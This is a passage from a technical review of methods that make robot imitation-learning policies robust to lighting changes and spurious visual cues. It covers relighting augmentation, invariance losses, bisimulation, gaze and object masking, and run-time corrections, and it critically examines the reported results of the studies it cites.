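Colour jitter changes a whole image in the same way, so it can't move a shadow or add a highlight to one side of a mug. *Physically-based Lighting Augmentation for Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoLight, a method that can do both. This is the study with the pear and the nut. Another version of the paper has "Generation" instead of "Augmentation" in its title.

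The method starts with the first frame of a recording. A pretrained network estimates the distance and orientation of the surface at every pixel, along with its base colour, its roughness and how metallic it is. Software renders the scene from these estimates and adjusts them until the rendered image resembles the original frame.

Next, the software renders the frame under a new light, which it takes from an environment map, a panorama that records how much light of each colour arrives from every direction. For each pixel, it adds up the contributions from all directions in front of the surface:

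new value = sum of (incoming light × share reflected to the camera × cos θ).

The reflected share depends on the material, and θ is the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the surface. A lamp at 60 degrees from that line contributes half as much as an equally bright one directly in front. As printed, the formula has no term for objects that block the light, so it does not produce cast shadows.

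The last step applies the new light to the rest of the video. For this, Jin and colleagues adapted Stable Video Diffusion, a video-generating model, to work from the relit first frame and the original later frames. They trained it first on pairs of simulated videos that show the same movement under different light, then on real robot videos with distorted colours, which it had to restore to the originals. The relit recording keeps the original actions.

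To check the relit images, they repeated recorded movements under a real blue lamp and compared the new images with relit versions of ten recordings. Their method produced images closer to the real ones than IC-Light, a relighting tool controlled by text prompts, and its images changed less from frame to frame. IC-Light works on one image at a time, so the light can flicker. Flicker may just add variety for a policy that receives a single image, but a policy that compares several frames could respond to it as if the scene had changed. The relit images still had weaker side shadows than the real ones, mainly because the environment map measured only 32 by 16 pixels.

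They then trained policies with crops alone, with crops and colour jitter, or with crops and relit recordings. The table shows successes out of 40 attempts under each light, 20 with the pear and 20 with the nut. "Reached" means the arm got to the object, and "completed" means it also put the object in the right place.

| Light | Reached: crops | Reached: jitter | Reached: relit | Completed: crops | Completed: jitter | Completed: relit |
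|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side lamp | 0 | 9 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Blue highlight | 1 | 19 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Dim | 39 | 37 | 40 | 21 | 11 | 24 |
| Red | 0 | 8 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 5 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue | 1 | 9 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 46 of 240 | 83 of 240 | 205 of 240 | 21 of 240 | 11 of 240 | 48 of 240 |

(These counts come from the paper's generalisation gaps. One printed value, for reaching the pear under the side lamp, would mean 1.6 successes in 20 attempts, so the table assumes one, which agrees with the overall gain reported in the other version.)

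That overall gain, 38.75 percentage points, is the average of two very different improvements over crops alone. Reaching rose by 66.25 points and completing by 11.25, from 8.75% to 20%. The gain in completing is the relevant figure for someone who wants a robot to put pears on plates. The 40.1% in this version is the same kind of average, taken after dividing each success rate by the crop-only policy's rate in white light.

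The relit policies succeeded 24 times outside dim light, while the crop-only policies never did. But most of these successes were with the nut, and all the policies almost always failed under pure red, green or blue light. The relit policies usually moved the open gripper to just above the object and held it there without closing it. Jin and colleagues suggest that strong reflections from the bright lamp may have disrupted the policy's view, and that the environment map did not reproduce these reflections.

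Under the side lamp and the blue highlight, jitter helped the arm reach the object but never helped it complete the task. In dim light, the crop-only policies completed 21 attempts and those with jitter completed 11. The difference may be partly due to chance, but strong colour changes could also have hidden details the robot needed to grasp the object.

The comparison gives relighting an important advantage. Jin and colleagues relit ten of the 200 demonstrations for each task, using six environment maps that each approximated one of the six test lights. The relighting policy was therefore trained on approximations of the test lighting, while the policies that used crops or jitter were not. The experiment shows that relighting can adapt a robot to known lights, but not that it makes the robot robust to lighting changes in general.

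A smaller experiment with the nut under red light supports the same conclusion. Adding recordings relit in red immediately raised the arm's rate of reaching the nut above zero, but adding many other colours made the result worse again. A policy that had learned to ignore colour should not do much worse after training on more colours. Each result came from only ten trials, so the decline could be partly chance. Jin and colleagues leave it to future work to find a set of lights that would prepare a policy for any lighting.

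This kind of adaptation is still useful. A laboratory that records demonstrations by day and knows which lamp it will use in the evening can prepare the robot without recording them all again. It may need to relight only a few of them, since varying the number of relit demonstrations from 10 to 100 made little difference.

### Edited colour with unedited depth

Most of these methods edit only the colour image, so if a robot also has a depth camera, the edited image may no longer match the recorded distances. The two still match if the edit changes only the lighting or the colour of a surface, as in the cup-stacking experiment of Davies and colleagues.

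If an edit adds a bottle to the table, however, the colour image shows a bottle where the depth image shows an empty table. A policy could learn to ignore anything that has colour but no height. That rule works on every edited image, but a real bottle has height, so the policy may be no better prepared for real clutter. A generated viewpoint causes a larger conflict, because moving the camera would change nearly every distance in the depth image.

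Methods that estimate the shape of the scene can avoid this problem. Jin and colleagues demonstrate one by dropping a 3D model of a distracting object into the reconstructed scene and letting simulated gravity settle it. Because the software then has the object's shape and position, it could draw the object into both images.

Even relighting can leave the color image inconsistent with the depth image. Real sunlight can make holes in an infrared camera's depth measurements, but a morning recording relit as a sunny afternoon keeps its undamaged depth. A policy trained on such pairs may learn to rely on the depth image in the conditions where the sensor performs worst. Deleting random patches of depth during training would be a crude precaution, and comparing them with the holes in a few real sunlit recordings would show whether they are realistic.

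## Can the encoder or training objective ignore lighting?

Training on altered images gives a policy many examples in which light doesn't matter, but the policy still has to learn the general rule from them. Researchers have also tried to build that rule into the training objective or the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers called a representation. They want two images that call for the same action to get the same representation. If a clean mug produces the same representation in daylight and in lamplight, the layers that compute the action can't respond to the difference in lighting.

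The difficulty is deciding which images to pair. Either a person supplies the pairs, or the training procedure has to infer them from actions and rewards.

### Same action for both images

A consistency loss penalises a policy for choosing different actions for an image and its altered copy. Let *x* be a recorded image, *a* the recorded action and *x*′ a copy of *x* with different lighting. Training then minimises

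‖π(*x*) − *a*‖² + λ‖π(*x*) − π(*x*′)‖²,

where π(*x*) is the policy's action and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is ordinary imitation. It is still necessary, because a robot that never moves would satisfy the second term perfectly.

In the earlier example of a gripper on a rail, every pair of weights with *w*₁ + 10*w*₂ = 1 fitted the recordings. If the altered copy changes the lighting level by Δ, the second term equals λ(10*w*₂Δ)², which is zero only when *w*₂ is zero, so the intended weights, 1 and 0, become the only perfect fit. Ordinary augmentation gives the same weights, but the second term does not contain the recorded action, so training can also use images without recorded actions.

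This works against a shortcut because a person has decided that the copy calls for the same action, information the recordings lack. But the policy learns to ignore only the changes that the copies contain. If they differ only in overall tint, the loss doesn't penalize the policy for relying on shadows.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, fine-tuned π0 with a related loss. They compare the action for the altered image with the recorded action, not with the policy's own action for the original, so the term is close to ordinary augmentation. The main difference is how they choose the alteration. At each training step *n*, the software picks the kind of alteration with the highest value of

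*r* + α√(log *n* / *k*),

where *r* measures how much this alteration raises the policy's error, *k* is the number of times the software has already used it, and α is a constant. Training therefore concentrates on harmful alterations but still occasionally tries the neglected ones. A separate output term adds small worst-case errors to the recorded actions.

The tests on LIBERO used 17 kinds of disturbance to the images, instructions, actions and surroundings. The table shows success rates for π0, π0 trained on randomly chosen alterations, the new method without its output term, and the full method.

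| Test condition | π0 | Random alterations | Without output term | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 96.0% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Changed lighting | 94.3% | 89.0% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Colour jitter | 61.7% | 54.0% | 58.7% | 69.5% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 90.8% | 93.8% |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6% | 61.8% | 71.7% | 76.6% |

The method helped greatly with dead pixels but hardly at all with lighting, where π0 alone had lost less than two points. These lighting changes must have been mild, since π0 lost 14.6 points under those in LIBERO-Plus. Colour jitter was harder, and the full method gained 7.8 points there. However, the version without the output term did slightly worse than π0 under colour jitter, and a version without the image and instruction alterations scored only 53.9%. The gain therefore either requires both parts or is partly due to chance in training.

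Training on randomly chosen alterations lowered success under both changed lighting and colour jitter, so adding more kinds of alteration does not necessarily make a policy more robust to changes in lighting. Guo and colleagues suggest that this policy overfitted to a few easy disturbances.

They also trained a real arm on four tasks with 25 demonstrations each. The disturbances included a neon light, added objects, errors in the motors and misheard instructions. When picking up a blue bowl, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of disturbed attempts and the new method in 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the figures were 65% and 95%. These averages combine all the disturbances, so they don't show how much the method helped with the neon light.

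### Same representation for both images

Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, apply the requirement to the representation instead of the action. A positive pair consists of two images of the same state that differ in viewpoint, lighting or clutter. A negative pair shows two different states. With *z* and *z*′ as the two representations, the losses are

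positive pair: ‖*z* − *z*′‖²

negative pair: max(0, 0.5 − ‖*z* − *z*′‖²).

The first pulls the two representations together. The second pushes them apart until their squared distance reaches 0.5, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same representation.

Neither loss needs recorded actions, so still images are enough. Yang and colleagues froze simulated scenes partway through a task and rendered them from several viewpoints and under varied lighting. They also used a video-game engine to create scenes without simulating physics, and filmed 50 real scenes in which the robot stood still. They combined these images with 200 demonstrations for each real task, such as putting a pen in a cup. They also trained the encoder to predict how the viewpoint changed between two images and where important objects were.

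Averaged over new viewpoints, distractors and lighting, success was about 40 percentage points higher than with ordinary imitation learning, and 18 points higher than with generative models that created new viewpoints, lighting and distractors. These averages don't show the gain under new lighting alone. About 7 of the 18 points came from the films of real scenes, which leaves roughly 11 for the method with simulated images alone. Each method had 20 real trials, so 18 points is a difference of three or four successes.

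The extra prediction tasks raised success by 25 points for new viewpoints and 32.5 for distractors, so pulling pairs together explains only part of the improvement. The study's best evidence about lighting comes from simulation, where the policy nearly matched one trained on the test conditions when the colour and intensity of the light varied.

The choice of negative pairs can let the encoder use lighting as a shortcut again. If the clean mugs come from morning recordings and the stained ones from evening recordings, the encoder can use the light to tell them apart. Yang and colleagues similarly noticed that, with mixed data, their encoder could learn to distinguish datasets instead of states, so they drew half of each training batch from the same task. In the kitchen, someone could spend a few minutes photographing a clean mug and a stained mug in the same place under each lamp, without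 using the robot. The two mugs under one lamp would form a negative pair, and the same mug under two lamps would form a positive pair.

### Keeping less information

An information bottleneck tries to do without such pairs. It penalises the representation for every bit of information it contains, on the assumption that training will discard whatever the task doesn't need. *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) illustrates the idea with a person catching a ball. If the catcher adjusts their running speed so that the ball stays at a fixed position in their view, they arrive where it lands without estimating the wind or the ball's speed.

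They train a policy by reinforcement learning to minimise

β × (expected total cost) + Σₜ *I*(*x*ₜ; *z*ₜ),

where the cost measures how badly the robot does the task, *x*ₜ is the state at time *t*, *z*ₜ is the representation, and *I* is the mutual information defined earlier. A large β favours performance and a small one favours compression.

The kitchen shows what this penalty can remove. Suppose that half the mugs are stained, and count the bits needed to represent the stain, the light or both:

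| Recordings | Stain only | Light only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained mugs always in lamplight, clean ones always in daylight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same pairing in 90% of cases | 1 | 1 | 1.47 |
| Light independent of stains, both lights equally common | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Daylight only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When light and stains are independent, dropping the light saves a full bit, and the bottleneck works as intended. When they always occur together, the light predicts the destination as well as the stain does and takes the same number of bits to encode, so the objective doesn't favor the stain. Encoding both takes no more bits than encoding one. In the last row, the light never varies, so the objective doesn't penalize an encoder that would react strongly to a new lamp. The bottleneck therefore helps least with the two datasets that cause the most trouble.

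Pacelli and Majumdar support their method with a theorem from earlier work, which limits the expected cost under changed conditions to a risk-adjusted training cost plus the information the policy keeps. But the theorem covers only conditions whose statistical distance from training (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), multiplied by β, is no larger than that amount of information. The distance is infinite if the new conditions include a state that had zero probability in training. In the first row of the table, a clean mug in lamplight is such a state if the light counts as part of the state, so the theorem does not cover the test that would expose the shortcut.

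In simulated ball-catching with colour images, the paper reports that the method made the policy more robust to image noise and a new brick background. The state consisted only of the positions and velocities of the robot and the ball, so the penalty did not directly discourage information about the bricks, and the improvement must have been indirect. The method estimates the mutual information with a second network that tends to underestimate it, so a representation may keep more information than the penalty measures.

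An older method targets only one kind of information. In *Adversarial Feature Training for Generalizable Robotic Visuomotor Control*, Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2019) first trained a robot with one simple object on an uncluttered table. They then trained a discriminator network to tell from the encoder's representation whether an image showed this table or a cluttered scene with other objects, while training the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. The robot scored 1.00 at pouring into new cups among clutter, compared with 0.53 and 0.37 for two earlier methods, and 0.86 at picking up new objects, compared with 0.67 and 0.49.

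They did not change the lighting, but a discriminator could equally well be trained to identify the lamp. In a dataset where light and stains always occur together, this would fail in the opposite way from the bottleneck. Any representation that reveals the stain also reveals the lamp, so the encoder could fool the discriminator only by discarding the stain as well.

### Comparing rewards and consequences

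Bisimulation groups states by what can happen next. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use a graded version, which gives two states *i* and *j* a distance:

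*d*(*i*, *j*) = maxₐ [(1 − *c*) × |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| + *c* × *W*(*P*ᵢ, *P*ⱼ)].

*R* is the reward for action *a*, *P* is the probability distribution of the next state, and *c* is at least 0 and less than 1. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between states. The effort of each move depends on *d* itself.

Suppose the same kitchen scene is seen in daylight and in lamplight, and the light stays on and affects neither the rewards nor the movements. Any action then earns the same reward in both scenes and leads to two scenes that again differ only in light. If *D* is the largest distance between two such scenes, *D* is at most *cD*, so *D* must be zero because *c* is below 1. The distance between a clean mug and a stained one stays above zero, because dropping them in the sink earns different rewards.

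Zhang and colleagues train the encoder so that distances between representations match this measure. For two recorded states with rewards *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, they minimise

(‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖₁ − |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| − γ*W*(*P̂*ᵢ, *P̂*ⱼ))².

The double bars denote the sum of absolute differences, *P̂* is a learned prediction of the next representation, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Unlike methods that reconstruct the image, this one does not train the encoder to preserve details such as clouds or wallpaper when they don't matter to the task. In a simulated highway-driving task, it reportedly learned to ignore clouds, weather and time of day.

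The definition handles correlated light correctly, but the encoder may not be able to learn it from the recordings. If clean mugs appear only in daylight and stained mugs only in lamplight, an encoder that measures only the yellow tint can put the two kinds of mug at the right distance, and the data contain no clean mug in lamplight to correct it. Bisimulation and the bottleneck both use only the statistics of the training data, which are the same whether the light causes the reward or merely accompanies it. Telling these cases apart requires changing the light without changing the mug, as in the interventions that de Haan and colleagues used against causal confusion.

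Even uncorrelated light may persist in the representation. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tested bisimulation in a simulated maze with five irrelevant random inputs and found that the encoder captured noise that was correlated over time. It attributes this to the next-state prediction in the training loss. The formula suggests why. If two scenes differ only in noise that changes completely at every step, their predicted next representations are the same, so the target distance is immediately zero. But a lamp that is on now will almost certainly be on at the next step, so for two scenes that differ only in light, the target is γ times their current distance. With a γ of 0.99, halving that distance would take about 69 rounds of updates. Room lighting changes so slowly that it is close to the worst case for this objective.

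Bisimulation is also hard to apply in practice because it needs rewards, which demonstrations for imitation learning usually lack. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) replaces rewards with controllability, meaning what the agent's actions can affect. An encoder trained this way might well ignore the ceiling lamp, which the arm cannot turn on or off. But the arm cannot stain a mug either, so the encoder might also ignore stains, even though they determine where the mug should go.

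### Encoders trained on other data

Instead of designing an objective for each task, researchers can start from an encoder pretrained on a large collection of images or videos. These collections contain far more kinds of light than any robot laboratory, so the encoder might cope with a new lamp.

Early results with pretrained encoders were disappointing. In the Factor World simulator, Xie and colleagues built policies on CLIP, trained on images with captions, and R3M, trained on videos of people. Both did well in the training environments but much worse under many kinds of change, although CLIP did improve on an encoder trained from scratch when objects had new textures. Demonstrations of other tasks did help their real robot, and Xie and colleagues point out that these showed robots handling things, unlike the data used to train CLIP and R3M.

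*Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* tries to narrow this difference with about 32,000 hours of video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. Its encoder, CAIP, learns to match each image and its instruction with the hand movements of the next two seconds or so. For image *i* and movement *j*, the network computes a score *s*ᵢⱼ that rises with the similarity of their representations. The loss adds up

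−log σ(*y*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ)

over all pairs in a batch, where *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and σ converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. This rewards the encoder for keeping whatever helps to predict the movement. That could include the room, since people chop vegetables in kitchens and type in offices, so the objective does not separate causes from correlations either. It relies on the variety of the videos to make most such correlations weak.

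The researchers attached CAIP and eight other encoders to otherwise identical policies for a robot with two five-fingered hands. Across six tasks under normal light, CAIP averaged 76%, followed by SigLIP 2, a recent encoder trained on images and text, at 43%. DINOv2 reached 42% and R3M 17%. In simulation with a simple gripper, CAIP's lead was much smaller. It succeeded in 28 of 36 attempts (78%), and SigLIP 2 succeeded in 26 (72%).

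They then tested three of the encoders under changed light on three tasks: pulling a lamp chain, dispensing soap and folding shorts. The extra lamp cast shadows over the workspace. Each score is an average of 36 attempts and includes partial credit. The percentages in brackets show how much of the original score remained.

| Encoder | Original light | Extra lamp | Dimmed light |
|---|---|---|---|
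| CAIP | 81.3% | 51.4% (63%) | 43.1% (53%) |
| MVP | 52.1% | 5.6% (11%) | 17.4% (33%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 36.1% | 22.2% (62%) | 24.3% (67%) |

CAIP scored highest under every light, but largely because its score was so much higher before the lighting changed. It lost 30 points under the extra lamp and 38 in dim light. The encoder from Qwen3.5, a vision-language model, kept about the same share of its score under the extra lamp and a larger share in dim light, although a policy that rarely succeeds has less room to get worse. These results show that pretraining on hand movements makes a robot more capable, but not that it makes the robot less sensitive to light.

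MVP's collapse fits Zhang and colleagues' argument against reconstruction. MVP learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and an encoder has to represent the lighting to do that well. But the encoders also differed in their training data, and a result from one encoder is weak evidence against reconstruction objectives in general.

Parts of the policy other than the encoder also affect robustness. π0 and π0-FAST share a pretrained vision-language model but produce actions differently, and π0 was 5.1 points more robust on average in the tests by Guo and colleagues.

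### Freezing or fine-tuning

Once an encoder is attached to a policy, developers can freeze it, leaving its weights fixed, or fine-tune it along with the rest. The gripper example gives a reason to freeze. If lighting enters the policy *k* times as strongly as the object's position, gradient descent from zero weights gives lighting a share of

*k*² / (1 + *k*²)

of the response. With *k* = 10, that is the 99% found earlier. If a pretrained encoder reduces *k* to 0.1, the share falls to about 1%, even though light and position still match perfectly in the recordings. Freezing the encoder keeps *k* at 0.1. Fine-tuning can raise it again, because a stronger lighting signal also helps to reproduce the recorded actions.

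If a pretrained encoder represents lighting strongly, freezing it leaves that signal available for the layers above to use. All the encoders in the CAIP comparison were frozen, and the policies still lost between 12 and 47 points when the lighting changed. A frozen encoder may also lack details that the task needs. SigLIP 2 scored 94% at dispensing soap but only 4% at folding shorts.

The evidence for freezing comes mainly from OTTER, the policy that Tsagkas and colleagues trained with a fixed vision-language model. It lost little performance under the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus, but π0.5, whose training normally updates the image encoder too, lost even less. The fine-tuning method also seems to matter, because OpenVLA lost far more than the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera, although both start from the same pretrained model.

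None of these comparisons isolates the effect of freezing the encoder, because the policies also differ in design, data or tasks. A direct test would train the same policy twice on the same recordings, once with the encoder frozen and once with it fine-tuned, and then change the lighting. Before running the robot, a laboratory can photograph the same mug under two lamps, and a clean and a stained mug under one lamp, and measure how far apart the encoder places the two images in each pair before and after fine-tuning. If the distance for the lamp pair grows relative to the distance for the stain pair, fine-tuning has made the encoder more sensitive to lighting relative to the stain.

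## Does marking the relevant parts of the image help?

When light and stains always occur together, the recordings can't show which of them determines where the mug goes. That information has to come from an experiment, a person who knows the task, or a model trained on other data.

Statistics can mislead even when the match is imperfect. De Haan and colleagues measured this in MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car rocks back and forth to escape a valley. Two inputs that influenced the expert's next action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about it. The expert's previous action, which was irrelevant, carried 0.654 bits, more than one of the real causes. A common test for causes measures how much information an input adds once the previous state and action are known. The three inputs added only 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so none of them would count as a cause under this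 test. The test fails because the previous state and action determine the current state, which leaves nothing for the true causes to add.

### Trying out possible causes

They address causal confusion by experimenting. They divide the observation into *n* components and treat each as either a cause of the expert's action or irrelevant, which gives 2^*n* possibilities. They train a single network to cover all of these, giving it each observation with a random selection of components set to zero and a list of those that remain. After training, changing the list changes which components the policy uses.

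They then look for the right list in one of two ways. In the first, the policy attempts the task with one list after another. A linear regression estimates how much each component adds to the total reward, and later attempts favour the useful components. Thirty components give about a billion possible lists, but the regression estimates only 30 weights and a constant. In the second, they find situations where different lists lead to very different actions, ask the expert what to do there, and keep the list that best predicts the answers.

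In MountainCar and the one-legged hopper, the first method needed only tens of attempts to find the true causes and come close to the reward of a policy that had never received the misleading input. The expert's answers also helped in these two tasks, though less, and did not help in the Atari games.

Images need an extra step because a single pixel isn't a meaningful cause. A separate network first compressed each game image into 30 or 50 numbers, which ideally describe separate things such as the ball and the paddle. Compression alone lowered the reward somewhat. In Pong and one other game, after trying out lists, the policy performed as well as one trained on compressed images without the misleading symbol. But the method depends on a clean separation. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the MountainCar inputs together, the score (closer to zero is better) fell from −137 to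 −145 with trial attempts and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

In these tests, the misleading input was the previous action, so its correlation with the correct action broke as soon as the policy began to act for itself. Room lighting is more difficult because the robot arm doesn't change the ceiling lamp. If clean mugs still arrive only in the morning, a policy that uses the lamp earns as much reward as one that uses the stain, however many attempts it makes. To break the correlation, someone has to switch on the lamp over a clean mug, or at least show the expert a picture of a clean mug in lamplight and ask where it goes.

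### Choosing the starting conditions

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid both rewards and expert queries. They use the fact that people who record demonstrations can usually choose how each one begins. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network to compress images into separate components and to reconstruct images from them.
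2. Record the expert from randomly chosen starting states.
3. Keep a component only if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that component and to one of the expert's first few actions.
4. Mask all the other components throughout, reconstruct the images without them, and train the policy on the result.

The random start removes links that earlier events would otherwise create. With unlimited demonstrations, the method provably never masks a component that the expert uses, although it may keep some irrelevant ones. The proof assumes that the causal structure stays the same over time, that the expert responds only to features derived from the true state and does so within a fixed number of steps, and that the probabilities vary smoothly.

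In one of two simple tests, a cart balanced a pole while a square in the corner of the image changed from green to red with the previous action. In the other, a two-jointed arm reached for a dot while a second dot showed its previous movement. In both, the masked policy did much better than ordinary imitation. It approached the performance of a policy trained with the corner covered by hand, but a gap remained for the arm, probably because the network hadn't completely separated the components.

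In the kitchen example, the method would require someone to choose a clean or stained mug at random for each recording, whatever the time of day. The light would then be unrelated to the stain, and the algorithm could mask the light. But even an ordinary policy trained on these recordings would have no reason to rely on the lamp. Masking helps more when the misleading cue reappears after the recording starts, as the previous action does.

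### Following the demonstrator's gaze

A person who demonstrates a task usually looks at the things that matter to it. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's gaze while they played 15 Atari games and drove in the CARLA driving simulator. For each image they drew a soft spot around the point of gaze, and added fainter, wider spots for the gaze shortly before and after. The training loss is

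imitation loss + (λ / *M*) × ‖*A*(*x*) − *g*‖²,

where *g* is this gaze map, *M* is its number of pixels, and *A*(*x*) is a map of how active the encoder's last convolutional layer is at each position. The second term rewards the network for being active where the person looked. The finished policy needs no eye tracker.

They tested the games with and without a symbol showing the previous action, following the experiment by de Haan and colleagues. The gaze loss raised the score over ordinary imitation by an average of 13.0% without the symbol and 27.1% with it, but these averages mix a general improvement with protection against the shortcut. The individual game scores allow a more direct comparison. Adding the symbol lowered the score by an average of 30% with ordinary imitation and 22% with the gaze loss. The gaze loss therefore prevented only about a quarter of the drop, even though the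 symbol was away from the gameplay and a player had little reason to look at it.

One likely reason is that each position in the last layer of a convolutional network summarises a wide area of the image. The loss controls where the network is active, but activity at the ball's position can still depend on a symbol some distance away.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove that a policy would be robust if gaze depended only on relevant factors and the encoder kept exactly the information in the gaze map. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. People get distracted, and a policy needs information beyond where someone looked, such as whether the traffic light is red.

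The driving tests included new routes with different combinations of weather and lighting. Using gaze improved on ordinary imitation by 8.5% on these routes and by 8.2% on familiar ones. With such similar gains, there is no sign that gaze helped with new lighting in particular. The tests also did not vary lighting separately from route and weather.

### Markers and spoken hints

*CIVIL* lets the demonstrator point out the relevant objects. Before a demonstration, the person sticks small printed markers on objects such as a cup, and a camera tracks their positions. During the demonstration, the person names what matters, for example "look at the light on the coffee machine". A segmentation model finds the marked and named objects, and software draws a box around each one and blacks out the rest of the image. The software also paints over the markers so that the robot doesn't learn to depend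 on them.

Training has two phases. In the first, an encoder and policy learn to reproduce the demonstrated actions from the masked images, while part of the encoder's output has to match the marker positions. In the second, a new encoder *c* receives the full image *x* and learns to produce the same representation that the first encoder *f* computes from the masked image *x*′. It minimises

‖*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*)‖².

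The robot then uses *c*, so it needs neither markers nor hints.

The second phase can reintroduce the shortcut. If a bowl always stands beside the cup, *f* has to locate the cup itself because the bowl is blacked out in its input. But *c*'s input includes both, so *c* can reproduce the cup's position equally well from the bowl. Dai and colleagues partly address this with what they call play data, which consists of extra images of rearranged scenes with marked objects but no demonstrated actions. Someone can move the cup away from the bowl and take a picture without steering the robot through the task again.

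Play data may also explain part of their best simulated result. The robot learned to pick up a block from demonstrations in which the block was on the left or right of a table. With 120 demonstrations, their method almost always succeeded with the block in the middle as well, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. But the play data came from randomly arranged scenes, so the new encoder had probably already seen the block in the middle, with its position marked.

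In a user study, ten people each taught the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, spending five minutes giving demonstrations with hints and five without. They gave about 9 demonstrations with hints and 11 without. Dai and colleagues then trained policies on seven minutes of each kind of data. The policies trained with hints brought the cup to the machine in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for those trained without. They failed to pick up the cup in 15% of tests, compared with 48%. Each rate is rough because it comes from only 27 attempts (nine arrangements for each of three training runs), but the hints were clearly worth the time they took.

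Their theoretical argument for hints is weaker. They claim that the number of demonstrations a linear policy needs grows exponentially with the number of features. But their own formula gives each weight a variance of σ²/(*Ns*²), where σ² is the noise in the actions, *s*² the variance of each feature and *N* the number of samples. This does not depend on the number of features. The total error over *d* weights is *d* times as large, so ten times as many features need about ten times as much data. Removing irrelevant inputs still reduces the amount of data needed, but the reduction is linear rather than exponential.

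### Letting another model choose

A vision-language model can replace the person. In the method of Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, such a model looks at 25 images from a demonstration, describes the task and lists the objects that might appear. A detector finds these objects in every image. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model also receives the expert's current action and picks the objects that matter for it. Software then draws soft spots around their centres to make a map *g*, and training minimises

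imitation loss + λ‖(1 − *g*) ⊙ ψ²‖,

where ψ is the activity of the last convolutional layer and ⊙ multiplies position by position. Activity on a chosen object costs nothing, and activity far from all of them costs the most.

In CARLA, with the same kind of driving data that *GABRIL* uses, this raised the driving score from 47.8% to 62.4% on familiar routes and from 12.2% to 30.2% on new ones. It also beat the best method based on human gaze by about two points in each case, but that lead is smaller than the standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8 points. The maps did about as well as gaze without needing an eye tracker. Without objects from the four previous images, the score on familiar routes was only 49.8%, perhaps because the detector misses objects in some images and the earlier spots normally fill the gaps.

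Gong and colleagues then put icons showing the previous action along the top of the image, and their policy's score fell to 44.7% on familiar routes and 26.8% on new ones. Penalising activity outside the chosen objects therefore did not remove the icons' influence, just as matching the gaze map did not remove the Atari symbol's influence.

They also tested a real arm, with 100 demonstrations for each of four settings. "Cluttered" means that there were distracting objects in the background.

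| Task | Ordinary imitation | With object maps |
|---|---|---|
| Lift carrot | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Lift carrot, cluttered | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Pull pot | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pull pot, cluttered | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The difference between 28 successes and 8 is far too large to be explained by chance variation between attempts. It is less clear that the maps removed a shortcut, because each setting had its own demonstrations. Ordinary imitation may have done badly in clutter either because it learned a false rule about the background or because 100 demonstrations were too few to learn the task in a more complicated scene.

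### Correcting a finished policy

All these methods require new training. If someone else trained the policy, the remaining option is to change its input or output while the robot runs. Simply blacking out the background can hurt performance. When Shi and colleagues tried it with π0.5, the success rate fell by 25 points.

BYOVLA, the method in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024), makes smaller changes to the image. It identifies regions that are irrelevant to the task, checks which of them the policy is sensitive to, and alters only those with image-editing tools. The policy then acts on the edited image. A box on the table that doesn't affect the policy can stay, which keeps the image closer to the images the policy was trained on. On real robots, distracting objects and backgrounds lowered success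 by up to 40% without BYOVLA, but the policies nearly kept their original performance with it.

Checking sensitivity takes time. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 took 0.079 seconds to compute one action. At that speed, disturbing ten regions one after another and recomputing the action each time adds about 0.8 seconds, before any editing. A robot that executes several planned movements between images can absorb some of this delay, but one that has to react quickly cannot. Finding objects during use is also unreliable. A method that depends on it succeeded in less than 15% of attempts on the real tasks tested by Dai and colleagues, partly because it lost track of objects the gripper touched.

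*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* corrects the output instead. It compares what the policy would do with the original image and with a copy from which the target object is missing. Any preference that remains without the object cannot be a response to the object. The usual form of contrastive decoding gives each action a new probability proportional to

*p*^(1 + α) / *p*′^α,

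where *p* is its probability with the object, *p*′ its probability without it, and α the strength of the correction.

Suppose a mug stands on the left, but the policy has learned to go right in lamplight. It gives left a probability of 30% and right 70%. With the mug removed, these become 10% and 90%. With α = 1, left scores 0.3² / 0.1 = 0.9 and right scores 0.7² / 0.9 ≈ 0.54, so the new probability of going left is about 62%. Dividing by *p*′ reduces the lamp's influence because the lamp lights both images, which makes this approach more promising for lighting than masking the background.

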